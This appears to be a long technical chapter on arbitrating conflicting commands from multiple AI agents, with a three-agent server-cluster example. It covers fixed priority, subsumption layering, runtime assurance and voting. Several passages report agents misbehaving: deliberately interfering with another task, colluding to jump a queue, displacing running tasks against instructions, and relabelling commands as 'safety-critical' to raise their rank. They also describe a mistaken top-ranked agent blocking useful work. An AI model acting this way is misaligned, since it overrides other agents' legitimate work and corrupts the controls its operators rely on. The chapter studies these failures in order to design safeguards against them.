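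In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), an agent whose edit to a file fails the version check receives the current text and a list of what has changed. The agent also gets a short reservation on the file, so that two agents cannot keep invalidating each other's edits.

Refusing a command can waste a lot of work, because an agent may have worked for minutes before sending it. Lyu and colleagues tested a conventional scheme that discards an agent's work after a conflict and restarts the agent. On their contested tasks, the scheme used 1.83 times as much model text as running the agents one after the other, and was slightly slower. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes tests of two protective schemes in a set-up where one agent edits and another reviews. Both schemes dropped the reviewer's contribution in every session, after the model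 had already produced it.

### What it costs to reject every conflict

Sequence numbers let a device reject outdated commands, but they are a poor way to choose between current ones, because the first command to arrive now wins instead of the last. Suppose all three agents read version 12 of server 7. If the isolation command arrives first, the version becomes 13 and the device rejects the shutdown, and the reverse happens if the shutdown arrives first.

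An arbiter can take timing out of the decision by collecting all the commands for a short period and rejecting those that conflict. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares this rule with four others in a simulation where agents move around a grid and each cell can hold only one agent.

The first experiment tested whether the order of responses matters when intentions stay the same. It used eight situations with six agents each, kept every agent's intention fixed, and processed the requests in all 720 possible orders. When the simulation carried out requests one at a time, the same intentions led to as many as six different end states. The worst case was a line of agents in which each was trying to move into the cell that the next was leaving. An agent whose turn came before the cell ahead was empty stayed where it was. The four rules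 that considered all requests together always produced a single end state per situation, as long as any ranking stayed fixed.

The agents then had 24 time steps to reach their assigned destinations. In the doorway task, six agents had to pass through a narrow opening. In the hub task, four agents had to visit the same central cell and return home.

| Rule | How it settles a contest | Agents finished, doorway | Agents finished, hub |
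|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rejection | Refuses every contender | 31.25% | 0% |
| Sequential | Handles requests in order of arrival | 89.58% | 100% |
| Fixed ID | Uses a permanent ranking | 91.67% | 100% |
| Random tickets | Draws a ranking by lot | 90.28% | 100% |
| Rotating slots | Shifts the ranking at each step | 88.89% | 100% |

Rejecting every conflict lowered the share of agents that finished in the doorway by 59 percentage points compared with random tickets (95% interval 50 to 68 points). In the hub, no agents finished. This is probably because agents rejected at the same time retry at the same time and conflict again. Joint rejection gave up most of the progress without any measured gain in safety, since every rule included a check before each move and no moves broke the simulation's movement constraints under any of them.

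The agents in these trials followed a fixed script and always took a shortest path, whereas a language model might wait or let another agent through. Chen and colleagues also examined archived runs with language models, but found no two valid requests for the same cell among 5,379 proposals. The harm done by rejecting AI agents' requests is therefore still unmeasured. But the mechanism would apply to server 7, because if the gateway refuses all three commands, the server stays expensive, the other servers stay overloaded and the intruder may still be there. Each agent then has the same reason as before to send its command again.

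The four rules that let an agent through differed by less than three points in the doorway, where it hardly mattered which agent went first. The order matters a great deal on the server cluster, because an intrusion can do far more damage in ten minutes than an idle server can.

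## Ranking the controllers in a fixed order

The simplest way to give the response to an intrusion priority over the response to an idle server is to rank the controllers in advance. Under fixed priority, the designer places the controllers in a total order, which means that one of any two controllers ranks above the other, and if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. A controller is active while it has a command in force that it has not withdrawn. At each moment the process follows the highest-ranked active controller, and if none is active it goes to its safe default.

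If the company ranks security above reliability and reliability above cost, the gateway isolates server 7 and refuses the other two commands. Once the security agent withdraws its command, the reliability agent controls the server. The cost agent can shut it down only when neither of the others has a command for it.

### Ranking controllers or ranking commands

A designer can rank either the controllers or their commands. *S5-SHB Agent* (2026), a design for smart homes run by AI agents, ranks its Safety Agent above all other controllers. If the Safety Agent and another agent send different commands to the same device, the Safety Agent's command always wins, whatever it is.

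In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) rank commands rather than controllers. Their arbiter for a 5G radio network gives first priority to commands that restore a promised level of service, then to those that raise throughput, and then to those that save energy. A controller's priority can therefore change from one command to the next.

When several criteria matter, the designer can compare commands lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words. The first criterion decides, and the second counts only if the first is equal. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks*, use such an order for robot arms that pass objects to one another. Say arms 1 and 3 both want to put a cube in the same spot:

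1. If the spot is the final destination of only one cube, the arm holding that cube goes first.
2. Otherwise, the arm whose cube will have fewer steps left goes first.
3. If the steps are also equal, the arm with the lower number goes first.

Arm 3 can thus beat arm 1, and the arms' fixed numbers matter only as a tie-break. A weighted score lets a large enough advantage on a minor criterion outweigh a major one, but a lexicographic order never does. The lexicographic order therefore protects the most important goal, but it can also give absurd results. If the first criterion on the server cluster is whether a command helps contain a possible intrusion, a command that responds to the faintest suspicion outranks one that would prevent a certain outage.

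### Speed, predictability, audits and ties

Designers usually choose fixed priority because it is fast, predictable and easy to audit, and never ends in a tie. The arbiter does have these four advantages, but each is less valuable when AI agents are involved.

Comparing ranks takes almost no time. The whole scheme of Yang and colleagues took 13 to 18 milliseconds per decision, while two schemes in which eight agents discussed each decision took 8.1 and 13.4 seconds. The Yang scheme had a success rate of 64%, within the 58% to 73% range of the four alternatives.

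However, the gateway can rank only commands that have arrived, so a quick shutdown from the cost agent still goes through if the security agent needs 90 seconds to assess the strange login. The gateway could delay every shutdown for two minutes, but arbitration would be slower. Alternatively, a simple login detector could immediately place a short hold on the server, and the security agent could decide later whether to keep the hold.

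The predictability of a fixed order is similarly limited. Anyone who knows the active commands can work out which will win, but it is hard to predict when an AI agent will be active or whether it will hold back when it should. In the *ClashBench* tests by Xie and colleagues, agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those runs they deliberately interfered with the other task. These agents had the technical means to stop the other task but not the explicit authority, which a top rank would give them. Cooperative agents may need less enforcement. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) found that telling agents the order was enough for the stronger of two models in a queue of software changes.

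An auditor can check every choice the arbiter makes from a log of the active commands and their ranks, but cannot tell from the log whether the winning command was justified. The log can, however, reveal that the ranking affects fewer decisions than its designer expected. Natanzi and Tang tested two agents, one meant to keep response times fast for one group of traffic and the other to save energy by reducing the network's total capacity. Their arbiter refused 548 proposals, none of them because of rank. It refused 537 because the requested shares would have exceeded the capacity and 11 because the setting had changed too recently.

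Those checks helped a second group of traffic, which fell short of its required throughput in 40.2% of measurements without the arbiter and 0.3% with it. But the traffic with top priority missed its response-time target in 92.9% of measurements, compared with 82.8% when no agents were running. Much of this comes from a noisy test platform, and Natanzi and Tang could not fully explain the difference. They do point out that the agent could propose only one change at a time, when it needed to raise its own share and the total capacity together. Its high rank was of little use under that restriction. The agents in this test were simple rule-based programs, so language models may behave differently.

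A total order never produces a tie, but many designs rank only broad classes, so two controllers in the same class can still tie. *Embodied AI in 6G Networks* (2026) uses four classes for robots and vehicles that share a space. Human and emergency-stop commands come first, then certified collision avoidance, then coordinated actions essential to the mission, then efficiency and comfort. Within a class, the arbiter admits only actions that keep a safe distance from the other machines. If the machines have not agreed by the deadline, each one brakes, hovers or slows down. Giving each controller a fixed number would break such ties faster, but the number would not reflect which command matters more. Breaking a tie at one device also does not prevent deadlock across several.

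### How much control the lower ranks keep

If controllers are active independently of one another, and controller *i* is active for a fraction *p*<sub>i</sub> of the time, then controller *k* prevails for

*s*<sub>k</sub> = *p*<sub>k</sub> × (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *p*<sub>k−1</sub>).

Suppose that 30% of the time the security agent has a command in force for server 7, and that the reliability agent independently has one 40% of the time. Security, ranked first, prevails 30% of the time, and reliability, ranked second, prevails 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of the time. The cost agent, ranked last, prevails the remaining 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time if it always has a command in force. If it has one only half the time, independently of the other two, it prevails 21% of the time.

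The agents are unlikely to be independent, because one incident can set off several of them. The table shows how much this matters.

| Security and reliability are active | Security prevails | Reliability prevails | Cost prevails, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| Together as often as possible | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Never together | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Security stuck on | 100% | 0% | 0% |

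When the higher-ranked controllers are active during the same hours, the lowest-ranked one, the cost agent, has more hours free to act. It matters more, though, whether they are active when the cost agent has a command to issue. Most of its commands are to stop servers when traffic is low, which is when the reliability agent is least likely to issue a conflicting command, so more of them may take effect than the table suggests.

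In a long order, the last controller rarely prevails. With ten independent controllers, each active 20% of the time, the last can prevail only when the other nine are inactive, which is 0.8<sup>9</sup>, or about 13%, of the time.

The problem in the last row of the table is the most serious. A failed sensor might leave a conventional controller stuck on. An AI agent can also get stuck on if it never finishes its investigation or loses track of a command it gave hours ago. While the agent is stuck, the arbiter works as designed and no other agent can use the server.

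### When the top-ranked agent is wrong or games the order

A top-ranked agent can take over even when it isn't stuck. Suppose the security agent mistakes routine logins for intrusions three times a day, and each time takes a healthy server out of service for eight hours to investigate. On average, one healthy server is then out of service at all times. The reliability agent may have correctly worked out that the service can't spare it, but it can't overrule the security agent, because a fixed order doesn't take the strength of each agent's evidence into account.

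The other agents may not object. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that once one agent was marked as an authority, downstream agents consistently dropped plans that met the required standards in favour of the authority's view.

Ranking commands by purpose avoids giving one agent permanent control, but if agents state the purpose themselves, they can raise the rank of their own commands. The reliability agent might send "add traffic to server 7" and lose, then send "prevent a safety-critical outage" and win. The second description may be true, since an outage at a hospital's supplier may well affect safety. But if training or feedback rewards the agent for getting its commands through, that encourages it to use the safety label more often. Eventually most commands are in the top class and the ranking no longer separates them.

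Huang and colleagues tested a ranking that agents could influence, though they did not test safety labels. Three agents each needed ten hours on one graphics processor, and only 20 hours were available at a low price. An agent that finished the first part of its job could move another agent to the front of the queue. The first agent did this in four of six trials, always for the third agent, because the second was next in line anyway. The third agent did the same for the first in four of the six trials. When the move was free, the two tended to use up the cheap hours, and the second agent could not afford to finish. A fee of $80 per move made the alliance temporary, and the second agent failed to finish less often.

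The experiment shows that agents can find such a strategy without being told to. But these agents were instructed to minimise their own spending, and there were only six trials, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often agents with ordinary instructions would do the same.

It is safer for the gateway to set each command's rank, using the sender's verified identity and the type of command. In *LeaseGuard*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a gate they built to stop newly started agents from displacing running tasks. An early version accepted the task identifier written in a request as proof of ownership, so a forged identifier was enough to displace a healthy task. The next version also checked who had sent the request, and refused the forged request.

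### Why one order rarely fits every situation

A fixed order can give an agent the wrong rank for the situation, even if the agent is honest and has good information. In *Situation Aware Locomotion for Dual Mobile Cobots in Shared Environments*, Moraes, Nunes and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed order with one that depends on the situation, using two simulated robots in a small workspace. The fixed rule, which always let robot 1 go first, succeeded in every trial at a simple intersection. In a narrow aisle where a loaded robot needed priority, it avoided collisions but ran out of time in every trial. It also failed every trial in which an obstacle blocked the path. The situation-dependent rule succeeded in all three scenarios.

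The blocked-path scenario is weak evidence about ranking, because only the situation-aware method could choose another route. The aisle scenario is a fairer comparison, but its 100 simulated trials were nearly identical, so they amount to one example of a fixed order failing. Moraes and colleagues also designed that scenario to require a different priority.

Belter and Głąbowski list several open questions about priority in AI-run networks, including how to rank controllers whose goals have no common measure and what to do when two are equally critical. The server cluster has both problems. There is no obvious way to weigh an hour of evidence against a thousand failed requests or a server's daily cost. A company may also be unable to say whether security or reliability matters more in general, but a total order requires it to rank one above the other.

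A fixed order based only on which controller sent a command does not account for whether the action can be undone. For example, isolating a server is easy to reverse, but shutting it down is not. This raises the questions of how to classify actions by whether they can be undone and when controllers should negotiate.

### Ranking by situation

One answer is to keep several orders and switch between them. Belter and Głąbowski treat priority as a property of a controller's role and circumstances, not of the AI model behind it. They suggest basing it on how critical the service is, what the operator's policy says and how soon a command would lose its value. One of their examples is a rule that keeping radio capacity available takes precedence over saving energy during peak hours. The three agents might use these orders:

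| Situation | Order |
|---|---|
| Confirmed intrusion, or any alarm while other servers have capacity to spare | Security, reliability, cost |
| Unconfirmed alarm while other servers are near their limits | Reliability, security, cost |
| No alarm and low night-time traffic | Security, cost, reliability |

In the second row, the company accepts the risk that customers will reach a compromised server, because losing the server would probably cause an outage. Another company might reasonably choose the opposite.

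Each row should rank all the agents in a single order. If separate teams write rules for pairs of agents, they may end up with security above cost, cost above reliability and reliability above security. No agent then ranks highest, and the arbiter cannot choose between them when all three are active.

Whoever decides which situation applies also decides which controller wins. If the security agent can declare an intrusion confirmed, it can choose its own rank, so the confirmation should come from a person or a separate detector. The order could also switch back and forth when traffic stays close to a threshold. Natanzi and Tang prevent a similar problem by waiting at least eight seconds before changing a setting again, slightly longer than the estimated seven seconds a change takes to appear in the agents' measurements. A minimum time between changes of order would work the same way.

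### Limits and expiry for the top rank

The designer can also restrict what the top-ranked controller may do. In *Embodied AI in 6G Networks*, a learned policy may choose among feasible actions but cannot override the certified safety monitor, so the highest-ranked automated component has a narrow job. On the cluster, the security agent could be allowed to isolate at most two servers without a person's approval, but not to shut any down. This limit would delay the response if an intruder had reached a third server, but it would also limit the damage from a mistaken agent.

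Limits on agents' operations should depend on circumstances. In 60 conflict scenarios with two small models, Zhu and colleagues found that a fixed list of banned operations prevented all unauthorised displacement of running tasks, but the agents completed only 15.0% and 6.7% of their own tasks. The full gate, which checked whether a healthy task was using the resource and offered alternatives, also prevented all unauthorised displacement, and the agents completed 91.7% of their tasks overall. When a prompt merely asked the agents to preserve running tasks, the agents displaced those tasks in 73.3% of cases.

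An agent needs an override to displace a healthy task deliberately. Each override works once, for one task, one operation and one resource, and expires after a set time. The security agent could have similar overrides. If each lasted 30 minutes and the agent had to wait an hour before the next, a security agent stuck in its active state would control server 7 for a third of the time instead of all of it. With the reliability agent active 40% of the time, the cost agent could then control the server for up to 2/3 × 0.6 = 40% of the time, up from zero. Without the required wait, the security agent could keep renewing its override and hold the server indefinitely.

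Protection can also expire while it is still needed. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a healthy task that failed to renew its claim in time lost its protection, and another agent could destroy it. If an override on server 7 lapsed during a real intrusion, the cost agent could erase the evidence. Before an override expires, the gateway should therefore check whether the reason for it still holds, and keep blocking shutdowns until a person has closed the incident.

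## Layering the controllers so that one can override another

Under fixed priority, the highest-ranked active controller takes over the whole process, even when only one detail needs to change. Layering lets a controller override single signals and leave the rest alone. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) introduced this arrangement as the subsumption architecture. Brooks wanted his robot, which wandered around a laboratory and a machine room, to pursue several goals at once and keep behaving sensibly when a part failed.

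### Complete controllers in parallel

Robot builders at the time usually divided a control system into a chain of steps, from sensing through planning to driving the motors, and the robot could do nothing until every step existed. Brooks divided it by behaviour instead. He defined levels of competence, which are informal descriptions of what the robot should be able to do. At level 0 it avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it also wanders aimlessly, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. The list goes up to level 7, but Brooks had built only levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

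Each level has its own layer of software. Brooks debugged the layer for level 0 thoroughly and then left it unchanged. The next layer reads data from it and can insert signals, while layer 0 keeps running. Layer 0 is a complete controller by itself. When it ran alone, the robot moved to an open space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd the robot through doorways.

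The layers consist of small modules that send messages to one another over fixed connections. The modules have no shared memory and don't acknowledge messages, which often get lost. A higher layer can override a lower one in two ways:

- Suppression acts at a module's input. The higher layer's message replaces the usual one and blocks further messages from the usual source for a set time.
- Inhibition acts at a module's output. It blocks the module's messages for a set time and puts nothing in their place.

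### One command's path through the robot

Suppose the robot is heading for the far end of a room when a person steps in front of it.

1. Pathplan, a module in layer 2, sends a heading towards the far end. At the input of Avoid, in layer 1, this heading suppresses the random one from the Wander module.
2. Avoid also receives a "force" from layer 0, which treats every obstacle the sonar detects as if it were pushing the robot away. Avoid combines the force with the heading, and the result bends around the person.
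3. Avoid sends the new heading to Turn, in layer 0. There it suppresses the command from Runaway, a layer 0 module that would simply move the robot away from the person.
4. Turn rotates the robot and passes the heading to Forward, which drives it ahead.
5. If the person is now directly in the way, Collide, also in layer 0, sends a halt signal to Forward and the robot stops.

Layer 2 changed where the robot was going without altering the halt signal. Under a fixed priority scheme that ranked layer 2 highest, it would have controlled the motors completely whenever it was active. The robot also has no central arbiter, because each override acts only on the connection where it is placed. A drawback is that Brooks does not rank two overrides that reach the same input at the same time, though either one is enough to block the usual signal.

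Lower layers keep working while a higher one overrides them. If the higher layer stops sending messages, its last override expires and the lower layer's commands get through again. Prescott and Redgrave (1996), in *Layered control architectures in natural and artificial systems*, see a parallel in the rat's defences, where reflexes in the spinal cord and brainstem lie beneath more elaborate responses from newer parts of the brain.

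This fallback works only when the higher layer stops sending commands, because even a bad command renews the override. With AI agents, layering therefore protects well against a crashed agent or an unreachable model, but not against an agent that keeps sending bad commands.

### Which layer should override which

In Brooks's design, the more sophisticated layer overrides the simpler one. Many safety designs do the opposite and let a simple protective layer override everything else. The two are easy to confuse because both use layers that can override others.

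Brooks's direction makes sense when the simple reaction is crude, as when the robot should walk around a person instead of fleeing. But it can also switch off protection. In an earlier memo with the same title, Brooks (1985) describes a layer 2 module called Grabber, which inhibits Runaway to take control of the motors before the robot starts towards a new goal. For two seconds, the robot cannot avoid objects that approach it. That was tolerable for a slow robot in a laboratory. An AI agent that paused the intrusion detector while it moved a database would create a similar gap in protection.

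*Subsumption and Fuzzy-Logic, Experiments in Behavior-Based Control of Mobile Robots* describes tests that reversed the order of priority between a wheeled robot's control layers. The robot got around obstacles significantly better with modified behaviours that used fuzzy logic to merge commands, so the reversal alone may not explain the improvement.

A designer can let higher layers override lower ones for some commands and do the reverse for others. Brooks's robot takes its heading from the top layer and its halt signal from the bottom one. The server cluster could also use both arrangements.

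| Connection | Simple layer | AI agent | Which overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic for each server | A script divides traffic evenly | The reliability agent favours faster servers | The agent, since a poor choice only slows the service |
| Stopping a server | A guard refuses to stop isolated servers | The cost agent tries to stop an idle one | The guard, since nobody can recover erased memory |
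| Isolating a server | A detector isolates it after a strange login | The security agent judges the login harmless | The agent, if the company trusts its judgement more than the detector's |

The third row is the hardest to settle in advance, and a cautious company might let the agent extend an isolation but not end one.

### Gat's criticism and the three-layer alternative

Robots with subsumption were soon moving around laboratories much faster than robots that planned every step, but they did less well at longer tasks. Gat's 1998 book chapter *On Three-Layer Architectures* discusses Herbert, a robot programmed to find and collect soda cans. Herbert was impressive but very unreliable, and Gat found no record of it completing the task without a fault.

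Gat suggests that subsumption lacks mechanisms for managing complexity. Its only way of combining modules is to let one override another's signal. He quotes an earlier critic, Hartley, who found that upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so engineers cannot design the layers independently. Even a small change to a lower layer could force them to redesign the whole controller. In Hartley's experience, lower layers should also sometimes override higher ones.

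The objection applies to the example robot. Avoid depends on the force signal inside layer 0 and replaces a particular message on its way to Turn. If an engineer rewrote layer 0 without those two connections, layer 1 would stop working.

In two later robots, Tooth and Rocky III, higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice and did not replace their results. These robots fetched small objects in dozens of trials without failing, although Gat concedes that Herbert had a harder job. Their weakness was that changing the task meant rewriting the program. At least three groups solved this in similar ways, with three components:

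- The controller runs fast feedback loops, such as following a wall. It should notice when a behaviour fails, and any memory it keeps should expire after a short time.
- The sequencer chooses which behaviour the controller runs next. It keeps track of what has happened so far but does no lengthy searching.
- The deliberator does slow work such as planning. The controller may change behaviour several times before the deliberator produces an answer.

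Gat's robot Alfred used this design in a 1993 contest. In one event it had to find its position in a maze, reach a coffeepot and deliver the coffee. The controller followed walls, the sequencer recorded the turns, and the deliberator matched them to a map and planned a route. Alfred was the only robot to finish, and one person had written its contest software in three days. It couldn't detect the coffeepot, so someone had to tell it when the pot was near. One contest is weak evidence, and Gat was promoting a design he had helped to develop, but the task was more complex than avoiding obstacles.

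*From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems (2026)* lists subsumption as a forerunner of today's AI agents. On the server cluster, a slow language model fits best as the deliberator. The reliability agent might set a target of eight to ten running servers, a script would decide when to start or retire one, and the load balancer would direct each request. The agent then never has to override the load balancer, and engineers can replace either one as long as the target keeps the same form.

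### A simple backup behind a complex controller

When a wrong command could do serious harm, a controller needs to be able to override another, not just advise it. The Simplex architecture puts a simple, trusted controller behind a complex one and switches to it when necessary. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Slides from Purdue University give the Boeing 777 as an example because it pairs a sophisticated new flight controller with an older one based on the 747's.

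Simplex is one of a family of methods called runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system as having a main controller that is not fully verified, a backup controller, a monitor that watches for danger, and decision logic that chooses which controller's command to use.

The monitor cannot wait until the system is in an unsafe state. *Certified Control (2021)* explains that the switch happens at the edge of the recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can always keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car approaching a wall. If the car is at distance *d* and can brake at a rate of at most *a*, it can stop in time only if its speed *v* satisfies

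*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

With *a* = 8 metres per second squared and *d* = 25 metres, the limit is 20 metres per second. A car travelling at 25 metres per second at that distance is already certain to crash, whatever command it receives.

In its simplest form, the decision logic repeats three steps:

1. Predict the state that the main controller's next command would produce.
2. If that state is inside the recovery region, let the command through.
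3. Otherwise, send the backup's command.

A system that starts inside the region stays there, because the second step admits only commands that keep it inside and the backup also keeps it inside. This holds whatever the main controller does, so that controller can be a language model or a human pilot, but it depends on accurate predictions and a trustworthy monitor, switch and backup. Mehmood (2021) describes a variant in which even the backup needs no proof in advance. The decision logic checks the backup's planned commands while the system runs and stores a sequence that passes, which it follows if the backup later fails to produce a new one.

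Runtime assurance has saved lives. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the F-16 fighter fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By 2021 the system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, according to Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021).

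Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false alarm would probably make pilots turn it off. The designers therefore timed the manoeuvre to start only after an alert pilot would have reacted. Similarly, a team running an AI agent may well disable a monitor that keeps blocking useful work.

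On the server cluster, the equivalent of braking distance is the time it takes to start a server. Suppose each server handles 100 requests a second, a new one takes five minutes to start, and traffic can grow by at most 20 requests a second each minute. Traffic could then grow by 100 requests a second before a new server is ready. The monitor should let the cost agent stop a server only if the remaining servers could handle at least 100 requests a second more than current traffic. With nine servers and traffic of 700 requests a second, the agent may stop one, but with eight it may not. The backup is a script that starts a server whenever spare capacity falls to 100 requests a second, which works as long as the company has servers left to start.

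No backup can restore the evidence in server 7's memory after a shutdown, so the monitor has to refuse the shutdown itself.

### When two monitors call for opposite actions

A system that faces several hazards may need several monitors, and their commands can conflict. Mark Skoog of NASA describes an aircraft on a collision course with another, close to high ground. The air-traffic monitor calls for a turn towards the high ground, and the ground monitor calls for a turn towards the other aircraft.

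NASA's software for such cases, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), has each monitor predict what will happen if it does not get control. A switch called the Moral Compass then gives control to the monitor that predicts the worst consequence. The monitors take their weightings from a common set of rules, which a regulator could supply. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, human safety comes first, then property, then the mission, so EVAA may sacrifice an unpiloted aircraft to avoid a piloted one. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* reports a flight test in which EVAA resolved conflicts between monitors near a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle.

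EVAA therefore has a central arbiter and a ranking, which subsumption was meant to avoid. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, accept this because several simple monitors are easier to verify than a single complex one. However, the aircraft may break the losing monitor's limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that leaves its permitted airspace by climbing away from the ground.

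The alternative is to combine the monitors so that the system looks for an action that satisfies all of them. A combined system for fighter aircraft discards any manoeuvre that would avoid another aircraft but hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues say that combining monitors gives better solutions but greatly increases cost and development time.

A security monitor might call for isolating server 7 while a capacity monitor calls for keeping it in service. A switch like EVAA's would pick one of the two commands. A combined monitor could start server 9 first and isolate server 7 five minutes later, but an intruder could use those five minutes. A reasonable compromise is to keep the monitors separate but have each one list acceptable actions. The switch would rank consequences only when the lists have no action in common.

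### How long an override should last

Subsumption overrides run on timers, and a slow AI agent may not renew one before it expires. Suppose an agent makes a decision every *T* seconds, and each decision starts an override that lasts *L* seconds. If *L* is shorter than *T*, the lower layer is in control for a fraction

(*T* − *L*) / *T*

of the time. With a two-second override and a decision every five seconds, the lower layer regains control for three of every five seconds, or 60% of the time. If the agent is isolating server 7 and the lower layer reconnects it by default, the server goes on and off the network every five seconds. This is a form of livelock, and an intruder can get in during most of it.

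Such gaps can be deliberate. In the 1985 memo, Avoid's override lasts 1.5 seconds and Wander picks a new heading about every 10 seconds, so Runaway can act in between. The 1986 paper gives the same override a value of 20. If that is also in seconds, steady wandering would block Runaway continuously.

To hold control continuously, the agent needs an override that lasts at least as long as the gap between its decisions. But a longer override delays the lower layer in regaining control when the agent fails just after sending a command. The table shows both effects for an agent that decides every five seconds.

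| Length of override | Lower layer in control during normal work | Longest delay after the agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 3 of every 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 5 seconds | Never, if every decision is on time | 5 seconds |
| 8 seconds | Never, even if a decision is 3 seconds late | 8 seconds |
| 15 seconds | Never, even if two commands in a row get lost | 15 seconds |

Agents' response times vary, so the typical interval is a poor guide to how long an override should last. Suppose an agent takes 3 seconds for nine decisions out of ten and 120 seconds for the tenth, an average of 14.7 seconds. A five-second override covers the nine short decisions but expires 115 seconds before the tenth is made, which averages 11.5 uncovered seconds per decision. The lower layer is therefore in control for 11.5 / 14.7, or 78%, of the time.

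The designer has to use the longest interval, *T*<sub>max</sub>, and add the largest variation in network delay, *j*. There is also an upper limit. If the process can tolerate a hazard for *H* seconds and the lower layer needs *r* seconds to deal with it, the override must end early enough to leave that time. Together these give

*T*<sub>max</sub> + *j* ≤ *L* ≤ *H* − *r*.

A suitable override length exists only if *T*<sub>max</sub> is at most *H* − *r* − *j*. For example, suppose the service can survive an overload for 60 seconds (*H*), the lower layer needs 10 seconds to respond (*r*) and network delay varies by 5 seconds (*j*). The override can then last at most 50 seconds, and the agent must never take more than 45 seconds to decide (*T*<sub>max</sub>). An agent that usually takes 20 seconds but sometimes takes 90 does not meet this limit.

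The interval between renewals of an override can include time spent waiting for tools as well as the model's thinking time. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents (2026)* compares three coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex CLI, and finds that all three run a sequential loop in which the model chooses the next tool at each turn. An agent built this way may be unable to renew an override while it waits for a tool, so a ten-minute backup job could mean ten minutes without a renewal.

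If the agent is too slow, the designer can narrow the override so that it never blocks the lower layer's emergency response. The upper limit then no longer applies to that hazard. A separate program could also renew the override for the agent, but it would have to check that the agent is still working. Otherwise, a hung agent would stay in control.

Some runtime assurance systems hold an override until a separate release condition is met, such as a clear flight path or a person's approval, instead of using a fixed timer. Hobbs and colleagues call such an override latched. Latching also prevents rapid switching at the edge of the recovery region. It suits the isolation of server 7, where the right time to reconnect depends on the investigation and not on the agent's speed. As with expiring overrides under fixed priority, the gateway itself should test the condition, so that server 7 does not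 stay isolated indefinitely if the security agent crashes.

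## Letting the controllers vote, or combining their requests

Fixed priority and layering let one controller's command take effect no matter how many others disagree. Under voting, the outcome depends on how much support each command has. The purpose of a vote depends on whether the controllers share a goal. If three copies of the security agent inspect server 7 and disagree about whether there is an intrusion, at least one of them is wrong, and a vote lets a correct majority overrule it. The cost, reliability and security agents have different goals, so a vote among them divides influence, and a majority doesn't show that the winning command is correct.

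### Voters with the same job

Suppose three agents judge whether an intruder controls server 7. Each is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two agents err, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three err, which has probability *p*³. The total is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Voting has no benefit when each agent is wrong half the time, and above that rate it makes errors more likely. When each agent is wrong 70% of the time, the majority is wrong 78.4% of the time.

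The designer can also require more or fewer votes than a majority. Suppose the agents vote on a command to stop all traffic to a server. Each agent fails to give the command in 10% of the cases where it is needed, and gives it in 10% of the cases where it is not. The last column applies the error rates to 1,000 checks, of which 10 involve a real intrusion.

| Votes needed | Stop missed when needed | Stop given when not needed | In 1,000 checks |
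|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.01 missed, 268 false |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.3 missed, 28 false |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 2.7 missed, 1 false |

The 27.1% is 1 − 0.9³, the chance that at least one of the three agents errs. Because most checks are of healthy servers, even the majority rule produces almost three false stops for every real intrusion. A company might accept that rate for an action it can reverse in seconds, but requiring all three votes makes more sense for a shutdown that erases memory.

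### Voters that make the same mistakes

All of these figures assume independent errors. Suppose instead that in half of all cases the three agents behave as one, all right or all wrong together, and that they err independently in the other half. The majority is then wrong

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 6.4%

of the time, more than twice the earlier figure. Adding voters barely helps. Five independent agents produce a wrong majority 0.9% of the time, but five that err as one in half of cases do so 5.4% of the time, and no number of agents can bring that below 5%. The rule that any one vote is enough suffers most. It missed only 0.1% of needed stops when errors were independent, and it now misses about 5%.

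Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Some engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately and choosing the output by vote. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran a million further tests and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

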